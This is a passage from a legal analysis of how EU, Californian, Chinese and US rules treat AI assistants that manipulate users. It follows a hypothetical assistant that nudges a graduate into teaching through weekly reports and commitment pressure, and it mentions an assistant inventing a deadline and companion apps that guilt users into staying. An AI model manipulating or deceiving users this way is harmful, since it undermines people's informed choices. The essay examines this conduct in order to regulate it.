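The technique must also have the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour. The Commission's original proposal covered only systems intended to do this, and lawmakers added "effect" later. The distortion is material if it appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.

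This condition is hard to apply to slow change, because it is unclear which decision the assistant impaired. The graduate needed very little information to agree to the early steps, and by the time they applied for teacher training, they knew far more about teaching than they had in the autumn. Each decision looks sound by itself, even if the graduate would never have agreed to the whole series at the start. A graduate who disliked the tutoring and applied only because they felt bound by their reports would have a better case, but they would have to show that the reports had impaired their judgement rather than just made it awkward to stop.

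The Commission's guidelines come close to the subject of goals by applying the rule on subliminal techniques to influence on how people form values and opinions, as well as on their decisions. The Future of Privacy Forum calls this criterion highly subjective and expects it to be hard to apply. The rule wouldn't help the graduate anyway, since they could read every message the assistant sent.

### Significant harm

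Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and can affect the person or somebody else. The Commission judges whether harm is significant by its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, and by how vulnerable the affected people are. It also considers cumulative effects, so harm that builds up slowly can count.

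The graduate would struggle to identify any harm. A changed goal isn't on the list of harms, and teaching is a respectable job. Suppose teaching pays €5,000 a year less than accountancy, or €50,000 less over ten years. That is a lot of money, but the graduate may have gladly given it up for work they prefer. A regulator who called it a loss would be judging the graduate's life by the goals the graduate had in the autumn.

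By contrast, the guidelines describe a well-being chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities to push them into excessive exercise without rest or water. This could cause a heart attack, which is harmful whichever goals we judge it by.

The Commission also expects a plausible causal link between the technique, the change in behaviour and the harm. This would be very hard to show for one graduate, because parents, friends and a winter of experience could also explain the change. It should be easier to show for a large group. If a company had tested weekly reports on a random half of its users, and that half had ended up with more debt or illness than the other, the company's own records would be good evidence.

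The table gives a likely verdict on three versions of the story.

| Version | Banned technique? | Impaired decision? | Significant harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small steps, and the graduate enjoys teaching | Arguable | Unlikely | No |
| Small steps, and the graduate applies only because they feel bound by their reports | Arguable | Arguable | Only if something like illness or serious debt follows |
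| The assistant invents a deadline, and the graduate borrows €15,000 for a worthless course | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Whether the threshold is too high

The Future of Privacy Forum describes the threshold as high. This is reasonable because Article 5 is an outright ban, and breaking it can cost a company €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Ordinary advertising, charity appeals and health campaigns all play on emotion. The Commission says that an emotional appeal is outside the ban if it is transparent and accurate, and that some manipulation may be acceptable if it does no significant harm. Without the harm condition, the ban might also cover an assistant that reminds a smoker of his promise to give up, and officials would have to decide far more often whether somebody's new goal was a good one, which few people would want.

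The strongest objection to the threshold is that it can miss a large total harm made up of small individual losses. The Commission requires the effect on individuals to be significant in each case. If an assistant manipulated ten million people into spending €20 more than they otherwise would have, the total loss would be €200 million, but no single loss would be likely to count as significant. The threshold also leaves out process harm, so a manipulative attempt that was never likely to hurt anyone is legal under this article. When someone's goals change slowly, the harm may not appear until years later, when it is much harder to trace.

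These arguments are compatible. It makes sense to keep a ban with such heavy penalties narrow, but then milder forms of manipulation need a lighter rule. The AI Act has few such rules for most chatbots, which usually face minimal obligations under it, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) notes.

### The code of practice and the Commission's powers

The AI Act also regulates the general-purpose models that assistants run on. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet this duty. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that providers that sign it must always examine, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

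The code addresses the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. It focuses particularly on influence that develops over several exchanges and that people can't reasonably detect, so it suits influence exerted in small steps better than a test of single messages would. Providers must study the risk before anyone is hurt, decide what level is acceptable, and report their reasoning to the Commission's AI Office. OpenAI signed the code a few months after dropping persuasion from its own risk framework.

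This code is aimed at risks far larger than an effect on one graduate's career. An assistant's tendency to steer millions of undecided people towards whatever keeps them using it might be a large enough risk, but providers largely decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, as they do in their voluntary policies.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to demand documents may matter most for influence that builds slowly, because companies hold the records of what happens to users over months.

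### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

Consumer law could provide the lighter rule that the AI Act lacks. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on 11 November, would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It would cover any trader that targets consumers in the EU, wherever the trader is based.

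Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that similar wording in the Digital Services Act applies only to online platforms and leaves out practices that other laws cover. The new ban would apply to every trader with an online interface and would not require significant harm. Fines could reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover in cases that the Commission handles itself.

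The proposal also lists ten manipulative designs that would always be illegal. They include fake notifications, needlessly complicated ways to refuse, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). If the graduate said they were giving up tutoring and the assistant kept asking them to reconsider, it might violate the last of these bans.

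#### Chatbots and agents

A separate rule, Article 17, covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use. Domínguez de Olazábal says it lists autoplay, endless scrolling, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions. Press reports on a leaked draft, collected by the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 in *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), described the last group as AI systems that prolong use by simulating human relationships. Fernandes and Palumbo write in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026) that this proposal and one on children's safety are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

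The graduate's change of career might not count as economic behaviour, since taking a job isn't a purchase. But *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. A regulator could therefore object to weekly reports that kept the graduate using the assistant, without deciding whether teaching was good for them. That would avoid the hardest question under the AI Act, but the case wouldn't address the changed goal itself.

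Article 26 has a separate rule for AI agents that can conclude contracts for a consumer. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that consumers would choose whether to confirm every contract, only some, or none. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the seller, the agent would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, even if the consumer had chosen to confirm none. An agent that enrolled the graduate on a paid course would therefore have to disclose a commission from the college. An assistant that only talked about teaching would fall outside Article 26 because it concludes no contracts, so any protection would have to come from the general rules against misleading people.

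#### The critics

Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, thinks Article 17's main weakness is that it mostly requires only a way to turn these features off. The Commission considered having them off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt companies' business models. In its consultation, 58 per cent of people who supported EU action on addictive design wanted consumers to have to opt in.

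The graduate's case supports this criticism, because someone who is embarrassed to stop reporting to an assistant may well be too embarrassed to switch the reports off. An opt-in would help more, as would check-ins that end unless the user renews them.

Other critics think the proposal goes too far. The ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, says there is no clinical evidence that the listed features cause addiction, and that a test of "excessive" use could apply to books and television. It has a point that "excessive" is vague, but a consumer law doesn't need a medical diagnosis to be justified. Showing that a feature keeps people using a service longer than they want to would be enough, and companies could test that.

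The industry association CCIA also fears that companies would have to monitor users to find out who was vulnerable. The proposal expands the definition of a vulnerable consumer to include misfortunes and circumstances that impair a person's judgement (Peters, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*). The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the articles on personalised advertising and pricing explicitly spare traders from collecting extra data for this purpose. That answers part of the worry, but it isn't clear whether the same protection covers chatbots that talk to people in distress.

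CCIA also warns that the ban on repeated prompts could cover reminders to turn on security settings. The ban could also cover reminders to the smoker who had asked his assistant to hold him to his word. An exception for reminders that users have requested would solve this fairly easily.

Some legal scholars are more positive. Christoph Busch, a professor of European business law, says in *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026) that the proposal fills gaps left by the AI Act, including on AI shopping agents, and seems to fit well with existing law. Sibony and colleagues welcome the Commission's power to extend the list of banned designs, which would let it respond to new tactics without a new law. They leave open whether the proposal protects consumers well enough from AI agents.

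None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, still have to agree on a text. The rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force. Busch and colleagues' article cites a timetable under which the whole act would be binding by 2030 at the latest.

### Companion chatbots

Lawmakers have paid particular attention to chatbots that act as friends or partners. In September 2026, the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would require companions and general chatbots accessible to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) describes this as a shift from regulating what a chatbot says to regulating how the interaction develops. For example, a companion might tell a lonely child that it missed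 them, promise always to be there and encourage them to come back. Each message seems harmless, but over months the child might come to depend on the companion.

This is the clearest recognition in these European proposals that influence can build up through steps that look harmless. The rule is hard to apply because a provider would have to predict before release when attachment will turn into dependency. Roeingh adds that the rule doesn't explicitly address training, although training can produce the agreeable, human-like behaviour that makes a chatbot feel like a friend.

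The proposal would also stop chatbots from reusing information from a minor's earlier conversations by default, except where safety requires it. If the graduate were 17, the assistant couldn't wait a month and then bring up the line they wrote about who they are. That would remove one of the main tools of commitment pressure, but it would also make the assistant worse at helping a teenager keep a promise they wanted to keep.

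California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. At least every three hours, they must tell users they know to be minors to take a break and remind them that they aren't talking to a human. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

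An earlier version of the bill would also have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to use a chatbot more, but legislators removed that part. The remaining provisions mainly cover disclosure and crisis protection. The graduate always knew they were talking to an AI system, so the law would do little for them.

China's internet regulator proposed broader rules in draft measures on human-like AI services, published for comment in December 2025. The draft would forbid providers from leading users into unreasonable decisions through algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or emotional traps. It would also forbid them from making psychological control or addiction a design goal, and from obstructing users who want to leave. The rule against obstruction is relevant to the companion apps that answered goodbyes with guilt and teasing. The rule on unreasonable decisions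 covers more than Article 5 because it doesn't require significant harm, but it also gives officials more room to decide what counts as unreasonable.

### American consumer law and enforcement

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 5. The Federal Trade Commission relies on its general power over unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

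A hidden payment from a training college could well be deceptive. The small steps would probably not be unfair, since the graduate has no obvious injury and could have closed the app at any time. This shows a weakness in the test, because commitment pressure makes people unwilling to leave even when they can. The commission has had more success against designs that make leaving difficult. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the commission's claims that it had signed people up to Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel.

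In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind the companion app Replika, €5 million after finding that it had lacked a proper legal basis for processing users' data and had no effective way of checking their ages. The authority could establish both failures from the company's documents and sign-up process, whereas a case about manipulation would have required evidence of how the conversations affected people.
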